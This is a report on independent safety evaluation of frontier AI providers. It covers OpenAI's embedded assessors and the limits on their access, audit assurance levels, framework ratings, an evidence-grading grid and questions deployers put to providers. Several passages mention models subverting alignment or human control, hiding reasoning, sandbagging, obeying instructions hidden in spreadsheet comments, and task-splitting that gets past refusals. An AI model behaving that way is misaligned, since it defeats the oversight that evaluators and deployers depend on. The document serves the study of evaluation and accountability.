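Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's promise by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced OpenAI's first four assessors. The terms come partly from OpenAI and partly from the assessors, and they differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
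| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control | Relevant code, training data and records, selected models and intermediate versions | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Covers one training run in the first phase |
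| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The questions complement one another. For example, finding no subversion in tests is more reassuring if the team also finds that models can't easily hide such reasoning.

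UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the Apollo team can see results from reinforcement learning, including the rewards and the available reasoning, and can query intermediate versions of models. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful but hard to enforce, since most unfavourable material about a frontier model is probably also confidential.

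METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining and decide which searches and experiments to carry out. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment's scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Any misaligned behaviour METR finds in the largest run will be important evidence, but finding none will provide little evidence about OpenAI's other runs.

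Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, explains the conditions of its work in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. OpenAI has to approve each staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

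The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious restriction, because providers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests detect deception in a released model but miss it in an unreleased one. The public report could include only the first result. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company would learn of the second. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee. The two organisations plan a longer assessment for early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. It would last about eight weeks, according to thezvi.

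Goodfire's role is closer to technical assistance than to an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI improve its training and will publish some of its own findings. thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. A possible sale would be a strong financial interest, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence. A deployer should not count Goodfire's findings as an independent judgement on OpenAI's safety, even if they are excellent.

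### What happens to an employee's remark

Apollo Research's agreement includes an attestation rule that bars the evaluators from publishing information from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo's access covers the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and publish what it finds. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers might learn that the company had declined to confirm something about its monitoring, but not what the engineer had said.

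Such a rule is defensible because employees can misremember or know only part of a story, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But OpenAI can use the rule to keep a true and damaging remark out of a report, and the evaluators may have no other way to prove it.

Restrictions on contact between employees and evaluators add to the problem. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't report a problem discreetly through the evaluators. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

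### Does this amount to "employee-like access"?

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November terms do not provide it, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mother Jones quotes a standard that METR suggested in October for independent experiments, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

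Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read them could see what staff tell one another when they aren't preparing for an interview, and learn which questions to ask. The messages also contain personal and commercial information, so a provider has some reason to restrict access, but it could do so without withholding every message.

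thezvi raises a more fundamental objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may establish that an alignment test is good, for example, without learning whether a bad result would delay a release. The planned follow-up could fill part of this gap. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

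Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of a standard explains why the parties had to negotiate details such as secure devices and the handling of informal remarks. It explains the narrow scopes less well, because OpenAI itself chose the phrase "employee-like access" and Anthropic had announced much broader terms a month earlier.

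The agreements are still worth having because outsiders will examine nonpublic training records and unreleased models, and two of the assessors have explicit rights to explain the limits of their work. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, considers the agreements reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. But readers who know only that OpenAI has "embedded assessors" would probably assume the assessors can do far more than the contracts allow.

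### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over access intensified because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers by early October. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who worked on the investigation.

According to thezvi, the reason given for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers have focused instead on what they see as OpenAI's retreat from its promise. Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already committed the company to more. Korbak calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants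 to abandon quietly.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but he has experience of the pressures on people who speak out.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what OpenAI's rules allowed. The researchers may have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule, OpenAI may have punished cooperation that the evaluators needed, or both may be partly true. In any case, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, which would make interviews less useful even if the contracts allowed more of them.

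### Government institutes and the size of evaluators

Government institutes are independent in a different way, because they don't rely on fees from the companies they test. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the agreements under which the two institutes test the company's models as voluntary. Under such agreements, a company can limit or end its cooperation, and the institutes still need it to provide a working test version. Testing can fall short even when both sides want to cooperate, as when a faulty configuration kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

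Most outside teams are tiny compared with the companies they examine. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. Apollo Research's six staff could provide up to 24 person-months of work at OpenAI if all of them work there full time.

Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More access might have made this problem worse, because the team could not read everything it already had. Outside evaluators need enough people and time to examine the material they are allowed to see.

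### Standards, pledges and laws

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, has issued one on minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements point by point instead of interpreting phrases such as "deep access". OpenAI and its assessors had AEF-1 as a starting point, but OpenAI's statement about missing standards can still be true, because conditions for evaluations in general may not cover everything that arises when outsiders work inside a company.

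MINT Research describes a related effort by AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding framework proposed AI Assurance Levels for grading audits.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November programme as support for this commitment. It may well be, since a company can keep a general promise to work with outside evaluators while giving them far less than employee-like access. Altman's more specific pledge is therefore the harder test.

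California legislators have considered stronger arrangements. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in civil lawsuits. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have required every developer to hire an auditor.

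Bills can change a great deal before they pass, and many never become law. Anyone who wants to rely on Illinois SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act bill should check the official record for the current text and, if it has become law, its effective date. The text also needs to specify which developers it covers, whether an audit is compulsory, and whether the auditor may publish the findings, since customers would gain little from a compulsory audit that only the company can read.

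Lawsuits may bring out evidence that evaluators are not allowed to publish. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested these claims yet. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath, without OpenAI choosing which ones.

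## How to judge the maturity of a provider's methods

There seems to be no agreed scale for grading how mature a provider's safety evaluation is. Several existing scales grade related things, and a high grade on any of them is easy to mistake for proof that the provider tests its models well.

| Scale | What it grades | What a high grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Confidence in an outside audit | Whether the auditor's findings were good or bad |
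| SaferAI's ratings | Written safety frameworks | Whether the provider does what it wrote |
| AI Safety Index | A company's safety practices in general | How good any particular test was |
| Capability maturity models | How orderly a process is | Whether the process measures the right thing |

### Confidence in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level depends on how long the auditors work, what they can see and how much they have to rely on the company's own claims.

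| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red teaming, interviews about who is responsible for what |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, checking for sandbagging and that the tested model is the deployed one |
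| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams, with tamper-evident logs | Unannounced inspections, testing hardware for tampering, attacks on the verification system itself |

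The grade applies to the auditor's conclusion, favorable or not, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a provider's safeguards are very poor. If a provider advertises an AAL-2 audit, customers know how thorough the audit was, but they still need to know what the auditor found.

Lower levels miss a good deal, and Brundage and colleagues are specific about what:

| Level | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect |
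|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems in areas they did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
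| AAL-3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with prompt investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the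 most advanced developers. OpenAI's November agreements include some of the access typical of AAL-2, but they are too narrow to support an AAL-2 conclusion about the company.

Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became common. But the paper also plainly describes the limits of the short, narrow assessments common today, which makes its account more credible.

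The paper's warnings about misleading audits may be more useful to an outsider than the levels themselves. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company or system that someone draws from a correct finding about one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier internal version runs elsewhere.
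- The provider relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result no longer describes the product.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when software splits the task into many small steps.
- The public interface is secure, but the stored model weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's filters.

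The same errors can undermine a provider's own tests. Even an excellent evaluation of one version on one day is weak evidence about everything else the company runs.

### SaferAI's ratings of written frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, grades what providers commit to in their frontier safety frameworks. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 0% means the framework does not mention it. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth 25% of the total.

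| Provider | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
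| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard. Some of the highest marks would require methods that the AI industry is still developing. But a provider that matched its competitors' best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median of 18%, so providers could close much of the gap without new research.

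Open-ended red teaming, which looks for risks that nobody has listed yet, makes up 20% of the area on identifying risks, and therefore only 5% of the overall score. Internal testing counts for 70% of the red-teaming mark and outside testing for 30%. An earlier scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, broke down the mark for internal testing. An adequate method, including enough time, resources and access to the model, counted for 70%, and the testers' expertise for 30%.

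No provider scored more than 10% for open-ended red teaming. SaferAI grades only what a provider's framework contains, so Anthropic scored zero even though it had published research on the practice in 2022. Full marks would have raised Anthropic's overall score from 34% to 39%, so the overall ranking is almost no use to someone who cares mainly about red teaming.

Scores on other criteria are more informative about how providers test. OpenAI got 90% for explaining how it elicits a model's abilities, Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%, and five providers got zero. Anthropic scored highest for letting outsiders repeat capability evaluations, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%. None of the 12 providers earned any points for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

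Some of these scores are already out of date. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42's was generous.

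### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than written promises. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, outside benchmarks, news reports and a company survey. One of the areas, Risk Assessment, deals directly with evaluation and has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- how openly the company describes its elicitation
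- human uplift trials
- independent review of the company's safety evaluations
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report flaws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for Risk Assessment. The institute ranks OpenAI first in this area because its tests are broader and it works with a variety of outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

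The overall grades also cover matters such as whistleblower protection and military use, so they can be misleading about a company's testing. Z.ai has a higher overall grade than xAI (D- versus F), but xAI scored higher on Risk Assessment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

Seven experts decide the Future of Life Institute's grades, although not every expert grades every area. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so one expert may care most about uplift trials and another about outside testing. This lets the experts use their judgement, but readers can't work out why a company got a C+ rather than a B. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It stopped collecting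 evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The index and SaferAI's ratings can differ for the same company. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the index puts Google DeepMind clearly ahead in Risk Assessment. Stelling and colleagues explain a similar difference with an earlier edition of the index. Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on threat scenarios and monitoring, while Google DeepMind's has more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other rankings also count research and model cards, and the results can both be right because a company can test more than it promises to.

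### Maturity levels for a process

Capability maturity models come from software engineering, where customers wanted to know whether a supplier could deliver reliable work more than once. The classic model has five levels. At the first level, success depends on who does the work. At the second, a team can repeat what worked on an earlier project. At the third, the whole organisation follows a documented process. At the fourth, it measures how well the process performs, and at the fifth, it uses those measurements to improve the process. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also uses a model with five levels.

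These levels apply easily to red teaming. At a first-level provider, a few talented employees attack each new model in their own way and take their knowledge with them when they leave. At a fourth-level provider, the red team knows how often its judge makes mistakes and how many known flaws its attacks usually find.

An orderly process matters because providers release models often, but a provider can follow a documented process and still run the wrong test. Suppose a team sends the same 500 harmful prompts to every model, records every setting and reports on time. If real attackers spread their requests over long conversations, the results are poor evidence of safety, even though the process is mature in the sense of being orderly. A skilled but disorganized red team might quickly find the flaw that these tests miss.

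### Criteria for a good test

Appendix 3 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for tests to have internal validity and reproducibility, as well as the external validity discussed earlier. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test situation and does not come from a flaw in the method. Reproducibility means that repeating the test under the same conditions gives a consistent result.

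Suppose a provider tests a new filter by sending a model 500 harmful requests. Only ten receive a harmful answer, so the provider reports that the filter stopped 98% of the requests. But the model would have refused 300 of them without the filter. Of the other 200, the filter stopped 190, or 95%. The claim about the filter therefore lacks internal validity, even though the count of ten harmful answers is correct.

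External validity depends on whether the 500 requests resemble real attacks. If they are all single messages in English, the result may not apply to other languages or longer conversations. To check reproducibility, a second team could repeat the test with the same model, filter, requests and settings. Chance would easily explain the difference if 12 requests got through instead of 10, but if 40 did, the first team probably failed to record something important.

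Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. Tightly controlled tests are easier to repeat but often less realistic than attacks by skilled humans, who never have the same conversation twice. A reproducible result can also be wrong, for instance if the judge always overlooks the same kind of harm.

NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency, covers similar topics, but only for automated benchmarks. It deals with choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It is therefore more useful for judging fixed test sets than open-ended red teaming, where testers make up many of the questions as they go.

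Providers have started to use this vocabulary. One safety and security framework, in a text posted by METR (2025), commits the provider to "scientific standards for internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", as well as state-of-the-art elicitation, open-ended testing and safety margins. This shows that the provider knows what a good evaluation should look like, but not that it carries out such evaluations. Even a valid and reproducible test does little good if the provider ignores the result.

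### A grid for grading the evidence

The grid below is this report's own and combines these criteria with the problems covered in earlier sections. It is not an official standard, and nobody has tested whether high grades on it predict fewer accidents.

| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Names only a topic, such as "cyber risk" | Names the attacker, the harm and the route | Also states the attacker's resources and which result would be worrying |
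| Elicitation | One simple method, or no details | Several methods and a stated budget | Tools and effort match the attacker's, and the provider shows what extra effort adds |
| Validity checks | Nobody checked the tasks or the judge | People checked a sample of results | The provider also reports the judge's error rates and shows that the test can detect a known flaw |
| Statistics | A percentage alone | Number of successes, attempts and tasks | Also an interval that allows for similar prompts and judge errors |
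| Reproducibility | Too little detail to repeat the test | A full record of versions, settings and procedure | Another team repeated the test and got a similar result |
| Independence | The provider tests and reviews its own work | Outside testers work on terms the provider controls | Outside testers choose their methods and can publish without approval |
| Link to decisions | No stated consequence for a bad result | A limit and a response set before the test | Also a record of a bad result changing a decision |
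| Upkeep | One test before launch | New tests for each major version | Any relevant change triggers a retest, and testers keep adding new attacks |

The grid works best when applied to one claim at a time. A provider may have strong evidence about its biological safeguards and weak evidence about prompt injection, and a single set of grades for the company would hide this difference. Readers should grade only the evidence they can see. If a document does not mention how many attempts the testers made, "not shown" is a fairer entry than "weak", because the provider may have recorded the number without publishing it. A report that follows the STREAM standard leaves fewer such gaps.

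To move from middling to strong, a provider usually has to show that a test could have produced a result the provider did not want. A provider can easily set a release limit that no model ever comes near, so a record of a delayed launch is much stronger evidence of a working process.

### Two statements about the same safeguard

Suppose two providers use the same kind of filter to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks. The statements are invented. Provider A writes:

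> We sent 12,000 malicious cyber requests, one message each, to the model with the filter on. Twenty-four received harmful answers, a rate of 0.2%. After we allowed for similar requests and grading errors, the 95% interval ran from 0.1% to 0.4%. Our staff checked 600 of the automatic grader's decisions. A second team in the company repeated the test and also got 0.2%. We had decided beforehand not to release the model if the rate was above 0.5%. We rerun the test whenever the model or the filter changes, and we add new attacks every month.

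Provider B writes:

> We wanted to know whether a small criminal group with a coding agent and a few weeks to spare could use our model to break into company networks. Five outside specialists attacked the product for 800 hours with the tools such a group would have. They chose their own methods, found one jailbreak that worked on most tasks, and checked by hand that the resulting code ran. We had agreed not to launch with such a flaw, so we postponed the release by a month and changed the filter. The specialists spent another two weeks attacking the new version and found no jailbreak. We approved their summary before they published it.

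Many readers would probably find A more scientific and B more convincing. The grades show why:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Weak: only a topic | Strong: attacker, resources, goal and unacceptable result |
| Elicitation | Weak: single messages | Strong: realistic tools, then two more weeks of attacks |
| Validity checks | Middling: staff checked the grader | Middling: specialists checked the code |
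| Statistics | Strong: counts and a corrected interval | Weak: no number of attempts |
| Reproducibility | Strong: a second team got the same rate | Weak: too little detail to repeat the campaign |
| Independence | Weak: only the company's own staff | Middling: outsiders, but B approved the summary |
| Link to decisions | Middling: a limit set in advance | Strong: a bad result delayed the launch |
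| Upkeep | Strong: a retest after every change | Weak: no plan for later versions |

If a weak grade scores one point, a middling grade two and a strong grade three, each provider gets 16 out of 24. The average grade is two, so both look middling, although only two of the eight grades in each column are middling.

The average hides differences that matter in practice. Provider A can probably tell whether last week's update made the filter worse, but it has hardly any evidence about a determined attacker. Even if every request independently had only a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A skilled attacker would also learn from the refusals, and A did not test for that. Provider B has good evidence about such an attacker, but only for the version its specialists tested. If B changes the filter a month later, it may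 not notice that the old jailbreak works again.

Different weights would not solve the problem. If threat model and elicitation count double, B scores 2.2 and A scores 1.8. If statistics and reproducibility count double instead, A leads by the same margin. Using each provider's lowest grade would be no more informative, because both would be rated weak.

Some grades are also debatable. The specialists broke B's first version, which shows their methods could find a serious flaw. Someone could reasonably count this as a positive control and upgrade B's validity checks if B had also reported how reliably the specialists judged success. With a profile, two people who disagree about that row can still agree on the other seven.

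Real ratings have the same weakness. In the SaferAI ratings, Anthropic's overall score is one point higher than OpenAI's, but Anthropic is 14 points ahead on governance and OpenAI is seven points ahead on analysing risks. A customer who worries about badly chosen thresholds might prefer OpenAI's framework, while one who worries that nobody has the authority to stop a release might prefer Anthropic's.

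### Do maturity scales reward paperwork?

Critics can object that a maturity scale mostly measures how well a company writes about itself. Documents are easy to score, and providers soon learn which phrases earn points. A small company that tests carefully but writes little down may score lower than a large one that can hire people to write policies. The score can also give false reassurance, because a reader who sees "75%" may assume the company has dealt with three quarters of the risk, when the figure may only mean that a policy covers most of the items on a checklist.

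Stelling and colleagues, who built a scale for rating safety frameworks, acknowledge that their method checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A provider could score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also earn points for outside audits even if it chooses auditors who lack the necessary expertise. The researchers add that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

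xAI's framework shows how far paper and practice can diverge. The company committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final version, which xAI published the following month, no longer included these thresholds. xAI still scored 22% for identifying risks, as much as Google DeepMind.

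Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could also become a "checkbox exercise". They considered only their two lower audit levels feasible in the near term, and auditors at those levels would be unlikely to detect deliberate fraud. A company that wanted to deceive its customers could therefore pass such an audit and use the grade in its advertising.

Written commitments still give outsiders something to check. People could criticise xAI for the missing model card because the company had promised to share its results. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can also be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. Without such documents, customers would have to rely on a company's reputation, which is even easier for the company to influence than a score.

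This defence is limited because a provider can also rewrite its promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line. Old versions show these changes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the provider explains it.

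A scale is also harder to game if its highest grades depend on events rather than policies. A provider can write a convincing account of its red-teaming process in an afternoon. It takes much longer to produce a failed test with a recorded date, a release delayed by that failure, a retest by the people who found the flaw, and a report that the provider had no power to block. A dishonest provider could invent some of these, but it would need other people to cooperate, and an auditor with access to logs and staff would have a fair chance of detecting the fabrication.

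The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat any maturity score as a safety certificate, whether it comes from the grid above or from the published scales. It is a weaker argument against using a profile to find missing evidence. Provider A's weak grades for threat model, elicitation and independence show that nobody outside the company has yet made a serious attempt to break its filter, but they do not show that the filter is unsafe.

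## What a deployer should request and check

Before buying access to a model, a deployer needs to know whether the provider's safety evidence applies to the product it plans to run, and which risks it will have to test itself. It doesn't need to grade the provider's whole safety programme.

### Nine questions for the provider

The table lists nine questions in order of importance. The first four rank highest because a deployer can act on those answers alone.

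| | Question | Good answer | Evasive answer | Enough if details are confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which version and settings did you test, and will we get the same ones? | Model identifier, test date, reasoning level, tools, and any differences from our version | "We test all our models thoroughly" | A signed statement that the versions match, or a list of differences |
| 2 | Which safeguards were on, and do they protect our account? | A list for each test and for our type of access | "We use multiple layers of protection" | The kinds of safeguard, without their settings |
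| 3 | Which failures do you know about, and which have you fixed? | Kind of failure, severity, fix, date of retest, and what remains open | "There are no known critical issues" | Descriptions without working attacks |
| 4 | How will you tell us about changes? | A notice period and continued access to the old version | "We continuously improve our models" | Notice without technical details |
| 5 | Which attackers and harms did you test for? | Attacker, goal, route and resources | "We test for misuse" | A summary of the threats relevant to our use |
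| 6 | How hard did the testers try, and how often did they succeed? | Tasks, attempts, successes, hours and tools | "We block 99% of attacks" | Ranges instead of exact counts |
| 7 | Which incidents have affected this model or its tests? | Dates, causes, affected versions and changes made | "We take security very seriously" | An account without victims' names |
| 8 | Who outside the company tested it? | Full reports, with their scope, funding and redactions | "Leading experts tested our model" | The evaluator's own summary and a list of the kinds of material removed |
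| 9 | How did you check the tests? | The grader's error rates, a sample checked by people, and a trial on a known flaw | "Our methodology is validated" | The error rates without the test questions |

Every other answer depends on the first, because a result describes only the version and settings tested. For example, a deployer that uses the updated GPT-5.6 at its highest reasoning level can't simply rely on safety results that OpenAI obtained at the lowest level.

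The same model can come with different safeguards depending on how a deployer buys it. A provider may have tested its chat product with a filter that its API lacks, or that API customers can switch off.

Known failures are probably the most practical item on the list. If a provider reports that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in spreadsheet comments, the deployer can delete the comments before the model reads the file. A statement like "No known critical issues" doesn't identify any problem the deployer can guard against, and its meaning depends on what the provider calls critical.

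The fourth answer determines how long the deployer can rely on the others. Confidentiality is a poor reason for withholding it, because a provider that wants to keep a launch date secret can still promise to leave the old version running for a month afterwards.

Asking about attackers lets a deployer identify which published results are relevant. Providers put much of their effort into biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, whereas many deployers worry more about fraud, leaked customer data and expensive mistakes. Asking about effort matters because a percentage is close to useless without the number of attempts, as the very different rates for Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

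Deployers should ask about incidents during testing as well as in the product, since the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation. They should also request a list of all outside evaluations of the model, including those the provider can't share. Otherwise a provider could hand over two favourable reports without mentioning a third.

Few deployers can judge a provider's automatic grader in detail, but they can use its error rates to correct the reported success rate.

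A salesperson may give an evasive answer because they don't know the details, so it doesn't prove that the testing was poor. The deployer should ask for a technical contact, set a deadline, and treat the item as missing evidence if no better answer arrives by then. If the provider objects to the length of the list, the deployer can pick the test closest to its own use, ask all nine questions about that one, and enter the answers in the evidence grid described earlier.

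### What to expect under a confidentiality agreement

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, distinguishes three channels for sharing information about an AI component: publication, a confidential exchange with the customer, and disclosure to a regulator or trusted third party. The paper deals with systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, but the channels make sense for other products too. Applied to the request list, they give roughly this division:

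| Channel | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Public | Tested version, intended uses, kinds of safeguard, known limitations, main results |
| Customer, under a confidentiality agreement | Raw counts, test procedures, open failures without working attacks, outside reports, details of incidents |
| Regulator or auditor only | Working attacks, unfixed security flaws, dangerous test questions, internal procedures |

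Schnurr's scheme places performance data and test procedures in the confidential channel, and security flaws and internal procedures in the most restricted one. A provider that refuses to discuss raw counts even under a confidentiality agreement is therefore stricter than the scheme requires.

Some providers may say that only a regulator can see certain evidence. The deployer should then ask whether a regulator has read it. Under the AI Act, a provider must hand over its evaluation results when the authorities request them, so results can be "available to regulators" even if no regulator has read them.

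It is often better to use a trusted third party. An auditor could read the restricted material and answer one question for the customer, such as whether the provider knows of an unfixed flaw that lets an incoming email trigger an action. That is much more useful than a general statement that the auditor "reviewed the safety programme". Schnurr notes that the Act provides no separate legal basis for this arrangement, so the parties have to agree on it by contract.

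### What EU law gives those who build on a model

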